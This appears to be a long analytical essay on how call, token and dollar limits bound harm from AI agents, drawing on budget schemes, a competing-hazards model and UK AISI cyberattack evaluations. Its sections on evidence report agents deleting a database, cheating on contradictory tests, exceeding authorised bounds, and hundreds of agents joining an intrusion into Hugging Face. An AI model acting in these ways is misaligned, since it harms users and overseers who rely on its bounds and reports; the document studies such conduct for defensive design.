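Some actions do little damage themselves but set off a process that other people or machines carry on. A false announcement from a company's official account can move its share price, even though the agent has made only one post. Self-copying software is the clearest case. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. It infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Each infected machine sent out further copies over its owner's connection, so the person who released the worm needed to send almost nothing. Limiting that person's outgoing data would not have reduced the worst possible harm, even if the limit had been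 ten times lower.

When an agent's action triggers a larger harm, the harm per unit of resources also depends on things the agent's operator can't see, such as how many vulnerable machines exist or how nervous investors are that day. An estimate based on the operator's own systems will leave out most of that harm.

An outside event can also trigger many agents at once, and limits work much better against that kind of harm. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulates fifty purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. When an alert warns that a supplier's prices are rising, many of the agents decide to buy at the same time. Every order is within its own agent's limits, but the total loss exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, averaging about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance.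 With a thousand agents, the loss was 48 times the tolerance. The parameters are invented, so the figures only illustrate the problem. Because each order adds to the loss, a limit shared by the whole fleet would bound it.

### A lasting change

An agent can share a folder with an outside account in one call. A contract that expires after two hours ends the agent's work, but the outside account keeps its access until somebody finds the change and reverses it.

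An agent's memory can preserve a change in the same way. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what an agent reads at the start of a session comes from files saved in earlier sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into those files, the agent loads it every time it starts. A cap of $50 a session limits the loss in each session, but the total grows until someone removes the instruction.

One remedy is to deduct from an agent's budget for each minute it holds access instead of for each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent can ask for extra access, and each grant uses up a budget for as long as it lasts. The budget refills at a steady rate, like a token bucket. If the budget holds 100 units and refills by one unit a minute, and a grant uses six units a minute, the budget falls by five units a minute and the access lasts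 20 minutes. When the budget reaches zero, the software revokes all the extra access. Helpers draw on the same budget as the agent that started them. Repeated requests use more of the budget, even if the software refused the earlier ones, and this extra deduction fades once the requests stop.

With such a budget, cutting the capacity tenfold shortens access from 20 minutes to two, so the limit does bound how long a grant lasts. But a grant that uses the budget more slowly than it refills never runs out, so the rate of use has to be set high enough to prevent this. The software can revoke only access that it issued, so the budget doesn't cover a folder that an agent shares through another company's service. Even access that ends after 20 minutes may last long enough for someone to copy the shared files.

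### When counting actions is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the opposite situation in *Low stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long time matters. Christiano wanted to study how to find a good objective for training an AI system without also having to deal with sudden catastrophes. His definition also gives the conditions under which rate limits work, though he wasn't writing about them.

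In the definition, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the AI makes every later decision well. The number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on what went wrong is k. The most damage it can do before they correct it is ρ × k. This is the maximum-harm formula again, with ρ as the harm per unit and k as the number of actions before somebody steps in.

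Christiano's ρ includes everything that follows from a decision, given the state of the world when the AI makes it. It therefore covers harms that can't be calculated by adding up the harm of each action separately, such as the refund that makes the card company suspend the shop's account. The PocketOS deletion had a ρ as large as the value of the company's data to everyone who used it, so even k = 1 would allow too much harm.

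In a low-stakes setting, Christiano hopes to keep the total loss from imperfect decisions within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

where T is the number of decisions. Suppose ρ is $2, k is 100 and the constant is one. Over a million decisions the loss is at most $200,000, or 20 cents each. Over 100 million it is at most $2 million, or two cents each. The average falls because the developers keep retraining the AI on its mistakes. A refund agent that nobody corrects can lose up to ρ on every decision for as long as it runs, and a rate limit only sets the pace. Christiano also concedes that the mathematical guarantee holds for simple kinds of models, and that for neural networks he has only informal reasons to expect something similar.

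He warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can get steadily worse without any single step looking alarming. A daily cap has the same weakness when nobody can interpret the log. Capping the number of actions is therefore enough only if no single action matters much and somebody can recognise the damage while it is still small.

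### Review, reversal and prevention

When single actions do matter, a developer might hope to compensate with careful review and good backups. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that for irreversible harm this can't work. They are researchers at the US Federal Reserve who write in a personal capacity, and they adapt the formula that banks use to estimate losses on loans:

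expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity is the damage times the share that staff cannot repair. The share they can repair is the chance of noticing the problem in time times the chance of then fixing it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of corrupting customer records in a given month, can reach 10,000 records and does $10 of damage to each. If staff would notice in time in 80% of cases and could fix 90% of those, they would repair 72% of the damage on average, leaving $2.80 per record. The expected monthly harm is 0.01 × 10,000 × $2.80 = $280, compared with $1,000 if they could repair nothing.

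Multiplying three averages like this usually underestimates the average loss, because an attack makes all three worse at once. It makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from staff and gives the agent wider access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, the product of the averages was $838, but the true average loss was $1,775.

Their main result concerns the worst 1% of sessions. They assume a company that will accept an average loss of $2,500 in those sessions, and an agent that takes an irreversible action costing at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of all sessions. In a million sessions, that is roughly 5,940 catastrophes. Even if review and backups removed every other loss, the worst 10,000 sessions would include all 5,940 catastrophes, and their average loss would be at least 5,940 × $50,000 ÷ 10,000, or about $29,700. That is almost twelve times what the company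 accepts, and more review or better backups can't lower it. To meet its limit, the company has to make most of the catastrophic actions impossible, and the cheapest acceptable design does this for about 99% of them.

The proof assumes that losses from different sources add up, and that review and backups steadily reduce the losses that can be repaired. It also assumes that the company considers a fixed list of attack scenarios and judges itself by the average of its worst sessions. Finally, it assumes that review and reversal have no effect on irreversible actions, which only prevention can stop.

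The result depends mostly on that last assumption. It is true of reversal by definition, but a reviewer who sees a request before the software carries it out can block it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that if review blocks a share q of the catastrophic actions, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − q. Claude Code's automatic check stops 83% of overeager actions. If it stopped the same share of catastrophic ones (a generous guess, since an attacker would try to get past it), the $29,700 would fall to about $5,050, still twice what the company accepts. To bring the loss down to that level, the check would have to stop about 92%. In the simulation, most catastrophes cost far more than $50,000 and the worst sessions lost an average of $147,979, so the check would have to stop about 98%.

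With better review or a more tolerant company, then, review could replace some of the prevention. The theorem applies to particular numbers and a particular arrangement of the controls, and Nagaraj and Lee say that developers have to defend the arrangement for each system. A check that misses even one catastrophic action in a thousand, however, does not lower the maximum harm. In another of their simulations, where review could block irreversible actions, about 6.6 catastrophes got through in every 10,000 sessions however much review the company paid for. At a million sessions a year, that is 660 catastrophes.

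The theorem also treats the list of irreversible actions as fixed, but a developer can shorten it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone exactly, only compensated for, or neither. A better model, prompt or planner can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, but changing the tools can, for example by adding an undo operation or postponing the irreversible step. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, a delay before deletion is a form of prevention, because it makes immediate permanent deletion impossible.

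### Grading actions by their worst effect

Developers can grade an agent's actions to find out which ones need more than a limit on their number. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a scale based on what the agent actually did.

| Level | What happened | Example from an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful | The agent refuses an attacker's instruction |
| 1 | A control blocked a harmful attempt | The tool it needs is missing |
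| 2 | A reversible change that affects only the user | It creates an unwanted draft |
| 3 | An irreversible change that affects only the user | It deletes a file from a drive with no version history |
| 4 | An effect on another person or a shared system | It emails the attacker's text to an outside address |
| 5 | New access or powers for someone | It shares a file with another party |
| 6 | A chain of harmful actions, each worse than the last | It sends data out, then deletes the record of doing so |

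The scale records harm that a success rate misses. In one test, a defence removed the most dangerous tools from GPT-4o mini, and the attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. One of the 55 runs still reached level 4, because the agent used a calendar tool, which the defence had left in place, to contact the attacker's address. In another test, a defence that marks untrusted text cut the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three out of 50. These counts are small, and all the harm came from GPT-4o mini, a weak model. The three other models in the study resisted every attack.

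The levels are ranks, so a developer can't add them or multiply them by a number of actions. They also leave out how many people an action affects. One unwanted email to a stranger is level 4. The PocketOS deletion would also be level 4, because the data belonged to other businesses too. It would stay at level 4 even if Railway could undo it in a minute, because the level depends first on who is affected and only then on whether the action is reversible. A developer can use the scale to see which tools need attention, but not to get a value for h.

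Whether an action is reversible depends on where the agent takes it. Owiredu-Ashley gives the example of adding text to a file, which is reversible only if the drive keeps old versions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, graded 536 agent tools on a five-step scale from harmless reading to actions that nobody can undo. They put 62% in the lowest grade and 21% in the highest. But when one of them reviewed a sample by approving or correcting grades that an AI model suggested, only 75 of 148 matched the original grades, and most of the others were stricter. Part of the disagreement was about who would have to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the result. Developers who use such a list should therefore check each tool's grade in their own system.

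### Choosing a better unit

A supporter of quantitative limits could reply that PocketOS was counting the wrong thing. A limit on calls treats a call that deletes one record the same as a call that deletes them all. Software that instead counts the records a command would delete, and refuses any command that would take the day's total above 1,000, would refuse the request that wiped the database. Cutting that limit to 100 reduces the worst case about tenfold, provided the records are of similar value. Other harms can also be measured in better units.

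| Harm | Count that misses it | Better count | What the better count still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Calls | Records deleted | One record that matters more than all the rest |
| Unwanted messages | Emails sent | People who receive them | People who get the message from somebody else |
| Damage to property | Dollars spent | Value of everything the action affects | Business lost during the repairs |
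| Access for outsiders | Number of grants | Minutes of access | Copies made in those minutes |
| Leaked data | Bytes sent | Records disclosed | A password or a key |

A limit in a better unit, such as rows deleted, works only if the software can determine the number before it acts. A database can count the rows that a command would delete. A command that deletes a whole volume doesn't specify rows, so the software has to either assume that it deletes everything inside or refuse it.

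Some proposed budget units are still too coarse. *MAGIQ* (2026) lets people limit how many times their agents may contact each other agent. The service that connects two agents takes the lower of their owners' limits and subtracts one for each contact. This stops one agent from pestering another, but a contact that shares a password counts the same as one that shares a weather report.

Muruaga's damage scores are more useful here because an agent can't access a resource whose score is higher than its remaining budget. If the customer database has a score of 0.6 and the agent's budget is 0.5, the agent can't access the database even once. A budget too small for a single action therefore works as an access control. This protects the database only if somebody gave it a high enough score.

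In Mohammadi's scheme, software outside the agents charges each action for the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. It subtracts the charge from the agents' shared budget before the action goes ahead. A draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract may have the same face value, but a company can cancel the first at no cost and may never get out of the last. The agents don't describe their own actions to the software, since a hijacked agent could call a final payment refundable. If the software can't identify an action, it applies the highest charge that might fit.

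In the simulation with fifty purchasing agents, the shared budget kept the loss within the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. It also limited the payments when an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The agents' individual limits let the whole sum through, while the shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces. A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the tolerance, did worse because it reacts to losses that have already happened. When its information was delayed, it stopped the agents at 2.2 times the tolerance. The drawback of the shared budget was that it approved only 14% of the orders that agents wanted to place during the price alert, and some of the rejected orders would have been good business.

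The charge for each order is 52% of its value, a cautious estimate but not a maximum, because in 95% of cases the company would lose no more than that. A $250,000 budget at that rate allows orders worth about $481,000, and if the company recovered nothing from any of them, it would lose all of it, nearly twice its tolerance. This practically never happened in the simulation because the recoveries were independent, but a supplier's bankruptcy could make it happen in one day. Mohammadi says the budget guarantees a limit on the charges, but it limits the real losses only if the prices are right, including for losses that happen together. For a maximum-harm figure, a developer would have to charge the full amount the company could lose.

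### Delayed deletion

Delaying permanent deletion limits the harm without any need to count records. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface that programs use deleted them at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirmed on 1 May that the interface now waits 48 hours too. The worst case then depends on how quickly somebody notices, as it does for a rate limit. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours have passed and the data is gone. A company that closes at weekends needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches somebody at home. The agent also mustn't be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin of deleted volumes.

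Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. PocketOS met none of these in full on the Saturday after the deletion. Its own backup was three months old, only Railway could reach the newer copies, and the rental companies were already using payment records to find out who had booked a car. A 48-hour delay with an undo button would have met the first two conditions. Crane could then have restored the data within minutes of noticing, but this would not have recovered any bookings the companies lost in those minutes.

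Undoing an action can also do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers then restored the original version, which erased both the agent's edit and the second writer's work. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, but it did not proceed when they overlapped. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work an undo can erase, so a long delay protects the data but makes a clean recovery less likely.

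### What no unit covers

A delay doesn't reduce the harm of leaking a secret, because the harm is complete as soon as someone else reads it. Any cap on bytes, messages or records that lets the agent do its job will also let a 40-character key through. Nobody can make the recipient forget it, and for the same reason Waghmare and Sufi put every deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the message later. These limits also don't bound the harm from worms and public announcements, because the operator can withdraw the original but not the copies or the decisions people made because of it. The same is true of losing something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a record, when there is no undo.

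For these harms, the only limit that changes the worst case is zero, which amounts to removing the permission. Waghmare and Sufi tested a less drastic rule. Once an agent has read any data in a session, their software asks a person before every call that could send data to a destination outside an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The software would have asked about that action in all 29 attacks, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires asking only before the agent changes something. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than under the simpler rule. All 11 additional detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way to send data out.

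Someone still has to answer those 1,904 questions, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its requests. One wrong approval can leak a key. If an agent can read a key and can reach any destination that a tired employee might approve, the developer's maximum-harm figure has to include everything the key gives access to.

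## How a limit changes the chance of harm

No call limit above zero would have capped the damage at PocketOS, because a single request deleted the database. But a limit can make such a request less likely. A coding agent allowed five attempts to get past a mismatched credential has fewer chances to do something destructive than one allowed five hundred. The lower limit reduces the expected harm, while the maximum-harm figure, which leaves out probability, stays the same. How far the expected harm falls depends on how else the run might have ended.

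### Four ways an attempt can end

In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) adapts a method that medical researchers use for patients who may die of any one of several causes. Bouke divides an agent's work into attempts, each with one of four outcomes: the agent finishes the task within its bounds, stops safely by giving up or asking a person, causes an effect outside its bounds, or carries on to the next attempt. An attempt can be a tool call or a whole try at the task, as long as the developer uses the same unit throughout.

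Call the chances of the first three outcomes s, g and e, for any attempt that the run reaches. Their sum, h, is the chance that the run ends on that attempt. A run reaches attempt number t only if none of the earlier attempts ended it, which has a probability of (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, and it then goes out of bounds with probability e. Adding this up over K attempts gives

chance of an out-of-bounds effect within K attempts = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

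Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on each attempt an agent has a 5% chance of finishing, a 2% chance of stopping safely and a 0.2% chance of going out of bounds (e). The chance that a run ends on any given attempt (h) is then 7.2%. With no limit, every run eventually ends, and the chance that it ends out of bounds is e/h, or about 2.8%. A limit of ten attempts roughly halves that chance, to about 1.5%, but it also cuts off the 47% of runs that are still going after ten attempts.

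A developer can turn the formula round to find the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance within a tolerance ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

For a tolerance of 1% this gives 5.97, so the agent gets five attempts, with a 0.87% chance of going out of bounds. A sixth attempt would raise the chance to just over 1%. But after five attempts, 69% of the runs have neither finished nor stopped, so the developer gives up most of the agent's work to lower the chance from 2.8%, which is what it would be without a limit. A tolerance of 3% would need no limit.

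The limit matters much more when the agent can't do the task. The table's middle column shows an agent with no chance of finishing, and the last column shows one that also never gives up.

| Attempts allowed | Task the agent can do | Impossible task | Impossible task, agent never gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 8.1% | 18.1% |
| No limit | 2.8% | 9.1% | 100% |

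The three agents have similar chances of going out of bounds within five or ten attempts. Within a hundred, the agent that keeps trying an impossible task is more than six times as likely to do so as the agent that can finish its task. A developer who has tested an agent only on tasks it can finish will therefore underestimate the value of a limit.

Bouke splits e into two factors, the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and the chance that its environment lets it through. The example's 0.2% could come from an agent that tries something out of bounds in one attempt out of 50 and gets through one time in ten. Better isolation or narrower permissions reduce the second factor. Halving that factor cuts the chance of an out-of-bounds effect within ten attempts from 1.46% to 0.73%. Halving the number of attempts cuts it only to 0.87%, and also stops many runs that would have succeeded.

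Running many agents raises the chance much faster than letting one agent run for longer. If a hundred agents get five attempts each, and each agent has a 0.00866 chance of going out of bounds, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00866)¹⁰⁰, or about 58%. One agent with all 500 attempts has a 2.8% chance, because it almost always finishes or gives up long before using them, whereas the hundred agents don't stop when one of them finishes.

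The 58% figure assumes that the agents fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one out-of-bounds effect could be anywhere from 0.9% to 87%. If copies of one model tend to fail together, as the forty refund agents could, failures occur on fewer than 58% of nights, but several agents are likely to fail on those nights.

### When the chances change during a run

The formula also assumes that e, s and g stay the same from one attempt to the next, but some evidence suggests they don't. Bouke cites research by Huang and colleagues in which research agents tried more shortcuts with each round of feedback. On long runs, an agent also has to summarise its history to fit it into the model's working memory. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents caused out-of-bounds effects in 87% of runs when the summary left out the rules on what they were authorised to do. An agent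 on a short budget may never need to summarise.

If the risk grows during a run, a limit reduces the chance of harm by more than the simple formula suggests. For example, if the chance of going out of bounds rises from 0.2% to 1% per attempt from the sixth attempt onwards, ten attempts carry a 3.8% risk instead of 1.5%, while the risk for five stays at 0.87%. A developer with records of each attempt can replace the constant with the chance measured at each step. Bouke presents the largest permitted K as valid within the model, not as a guarantee.

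A developer would need a record of about 1,500 attempts without the agent going out of bounds to support the example's 0.2%. With that record, the developer could be 95% confident that the chance per attempt was below about 0.2%, provided the attempts were independent and resembled future ones.

### Incidents and evaluations through the model

To see whether published evidence could supply the numbers, Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. An incident counted if an agent had caused or attempted something outside its bounds and a primary source, such as the developer's report, described it. An evaluation counted if an agent acted over several steps and researchers measured an outcome such as unauthorised actions, stopping or running out of budget.

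In six of the 22 incidents, the agents had tasks they couldn't complete within their bounds, and nine other reports don't make clear whether the task was possible. In thirteen incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five reports don't mention stopping. In one of the remaining cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that didn't work because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. In the model's terms, the agent was willing to stop, but its chance of stopping safely was zero because the software didn't carry out the request.

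The largest incident supports the column for impossible tasks. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

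That ratio overstates how much more dangerous each attempt was. Agents presumably spent longer on tasks they couldn't solve, so those tasks had more attempts that could go wrong, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of attempts. Bouke makes this point too and treats the 47 as a comparison between tasks, not attempts. Developers have a reason to limit attempts whether the unsolved tasks had more attempts or more dangerous ones.

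Twenty of the 22 incidents involved a real effect outside the agent's bounds, and in 19 the environment allowed internet connections that it should have blocked or restricted. These proportions can't show how often barriers fail, because people usually report an incident only after a barrier has failed, and nobody counted the attempts that the barriers stopped.

Evaluations could count them, but most don't. Bouke's audit found the following.

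| What the evaluation reports | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds effects, or cheating on the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these as outcomes of their own | 20 |
| Records of each step, in full or in part | 26 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of budget separately from failing, at least in part | 20 |
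| Whether the agent knows its budget, at least in part | 10 |
| Everything the model needs | 0 |

The example's percentages are invented because no published evaluation contains enough data to replace all of them. If an evaluation records "failed" both for an agent that gave up safely and for one that ran out of attempts, nobody can tell from its results what would have happened with a larger budget.

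Bouke made the first pass through the sources alone and designed the questions around the model, so they favour the data that the model needs. A second reader, who had not seen the first answers, agreed with Bouke in 77% of incidents on whether the agent had stopped safely, but in only 55% on whether the task was possible. In most of the disagreements about possibility, one reader gave an answer and the other chose "unknown". The broad finding about evaluations is more reliable, because no evaluation has all the data even if every doubtful answer is resolved in its favour.

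Giving an agent a way out can reduce cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person instead. Bouke warns that the option may have changed the agent's whole approach as well as making it easier to stop. The result still suggests that a developer who limits attempts should also give the agent a working way to give up before it reaches the limit. Not every model will use one. Cheng and colleagues took away a tool that agents needed for 1,036 tasks, and the agents carried on anyway in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model.

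### Token budgets and simulated cyberattacks

The clearest measurements of what a bigger budget lets an agent do come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI instructs models to attack simulated computer networks and records how far they get with different token budgets. The tests measure how much protection a token budget gives if an agent attacks, for example because someone has taken it over, but not how often an ordinary agent would attack.

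*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI ran them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and on a smaller industrial one. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens and showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, so cutting it from 100 million to 10 million would reduce performance by at most about 37%. By comparison, cutting the refund shop's daily cap tenfold cut its worst loss tenfold.

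AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the same pattern on shorter tasks, which each test one or a few skills. Every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Halving the 50 million would lower the success rate only to about 25%, and lowering it to 15% would require cutting the budget to about 7 million.

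Spending caps give little protection at these prices. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a cap of $100 per run wouldn't have stopped any of them. A cap per run also doesn't limit how many runs an attacker starts. If each run had a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs would be 72%.

For a long task, there may be a budget below which the agent can't succeed at all. In general, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time the task takes a skilled person. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack, which it calls The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it had tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. That figure applies only to the models AISI had tested by then, so a cap of 20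 million tokens might not stop a newer model from completing the attack.

Newer models get much further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. On the shorter tasks, AISI uses a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, within the same limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of tasks models could do was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. At that rate, an agent with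 the same token limit could do tasks almost six times as long after a year.

AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and that version became the first model to complete both the company network and the industrial network. A developer who re-tests a token budget only when the model's name changes would have missed that improvement.

Newer models gain more from each increase in the token budget. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the strongest models could do from about two hours to about 14 hours. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the set of tests. Extra tokens help less where an agent can't check its own work. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so the logarithmic rule may not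 hold for an agent that gives advice.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network yet, which has stronger defences than earlier ones and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the typical cost of a success.

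| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

A cap of $200 per run would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, since half of them cost $429 or more, but it would have allowed at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so it would have fitted into the 12 hours when nobody watches the shop's refund agents.

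AISI tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. Zero Energy had no staff watching for intruders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that a limit had put the network out of its reach. The results are therefore a poor guide to attacks on a real company, but the comparison between the two Astra models is less affected because both faced the same network with no staff watching.

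A dollar cap goes out of date even if the model stays the same, because prices fall. The amount of work it buys also varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with the leading companies' private models. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an $85 cap would pay for about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro. That model got less far in the 32-step attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so cheap tokens don't fully make up for a weaker model. But GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks, and where both always succeeded, it cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

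The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading private models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines sets its budget, so an operator's limit protects others only from that operator's own agents.

A token or dollar budget chosen to keep a dangerous task out of an agent's reach may therefore stop working within a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and by mid-November AISI had finished testing a model that broke into the same network in every run. A developer who relies on such a budget has to test again with each new model and version, at several budgets, including some well above the one in use. If performance is still rising at the highest budget tested, the developer doesn't yet know how close the agent is to completing the dangerous task.

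### Stopping halfway

A limit can also cause harm that would not have happened without it. Suppose a hotel's agent moves each booking to new dates in three calls, which cancel the old room, book the new one and send an email. With a limit of 100 calls, the agent moves 33 guests and cancels the 34th guest's old room. The software then refuses the call to book the new one, and the guest arrives to find no room. Forty agents with such limits could leave forty guests in this position. Forty agents sharing one budget could do the same, because the budget may run out while all of them are in the middle of a change.

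Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that ordinary resource limits suit agents badly. An operating system gives a program a fixed amount of memory or time and ends it if it uses more. By then, an agent may already have spent a great deal or done something irreversible, and ending it can also destroy its plans and what it has learned. Foster wants software that predicts an agent's use and intervenes before the budget runs out, and agents that simplify their work as the budget runs low.

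This argument rests on reasoning rather than an experiment. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports complaints from users that much of their token allowance went on answers the AI never finished. These complaints are evidence that limits interrupt work often enough to annoy people, but they concern wasted tokens and don't show how often an interruption leaves a customer's records half changed.

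The hotel can avoid most of the harm by having the software start on a guest only if three calls remain, so that it stops after the 33rd guest with one call unused. This is like reserving the maximum cost of a call before making it, but for a group of calls. The agent could also book the new room before it cancels the old one. An interruption would then leave the guest with two rooms, which is easier to fix than none. The staff would learn which guest to check from a written handoff, like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve time for.

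Some jobs need too many calls to reserve them all before starting. An agent that moves a company's records to a new system might need 50,000 calls, and a limit high enough to reserve them all would do little to bound the harm. The developer then has to divide the job into stages that each leave the records in a usable state. If that isn't possible, the maximum-harm figure has to include the harm from a job abandoned at its worst point.

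An emergency stop also risks leaving a job unfinished, with less chance to prepare for it. Stopping a hijacked agent at once is usually right, since letting it finish may be worse than leaving the job undone. Running out of budget is not a sign of an attack, so the software can normally let the current job finish. This raises the real limit by the size of one job per agent, which the developer has to count in N.

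### Using up the budget of a service that people need

A limit that stops a runaway agent also stops any useful work the agent was doing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. The limit presumably saved the university money, but the rest of the class had no tokens left.

An attacker could do the same on purpose. If someone tricks the shop's forty agents into paying 25 false refunds of $200 just after midnight, the shared cap limits the theft to $5,000, but no honest customer gets a refund until the following midnight. A day's wait for a refund is a nuisance, but if a hospital's agent ordered medicines under a similar cap, the wait could do more harm than the cap prevented.

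The attacker does not need to make money from this. If each enquiry costs the shop 50 cents in model fees and costs the sender nothing, a thousand enquiries use up a $500 daily budget. Lowering the budget makes the attack easier, since a $50 budget would run out after a hundred enquiries. The right limit therefore depends on whether spending more money or running out of budget sooner is worse for that service.

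Separate budgets would keep one faulty agent from using up the others' money, but if the shop split its $5,000 equally, each agent would have $125 a day, which isn't enough for a single $200 refund. The shop could instead set aside $1,000 of the cap for refunds that a person approves. It would still pay out at most $5,000 a day, and some customers would get their money even after an attack. It could also limit how many enquiries it accepts from one customer, although an attacker with many accounts could get round that.

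An agent's monitor needs its own budget. If the two share one, an agent stuck in a loop can use up the tokens the monitor needs to notice the loop. The agent would usually stop at the same moment, but a program it had already started on another machine would keep running unmonitored.

The student's story is an anecdote, as is the account of the customer whose application went down when Google's $250 ceiling didn't rise. They show that limits can cut off useful services, but not how often this happens or how often an attacker causes it.

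### Agents that know the budget is short

A limit may also change how an agent behaves before the agent reaches it. An agent that knows it has two attempts left might stop work and ask for help, or it might skip a check, guess, or try a route it would otherwise avoid. In Bouke's model, the chances of finishing, stopping safely and going out of bounds would then depend on how many attempts remain, and measurements made under one limit wouldn't apply to another.

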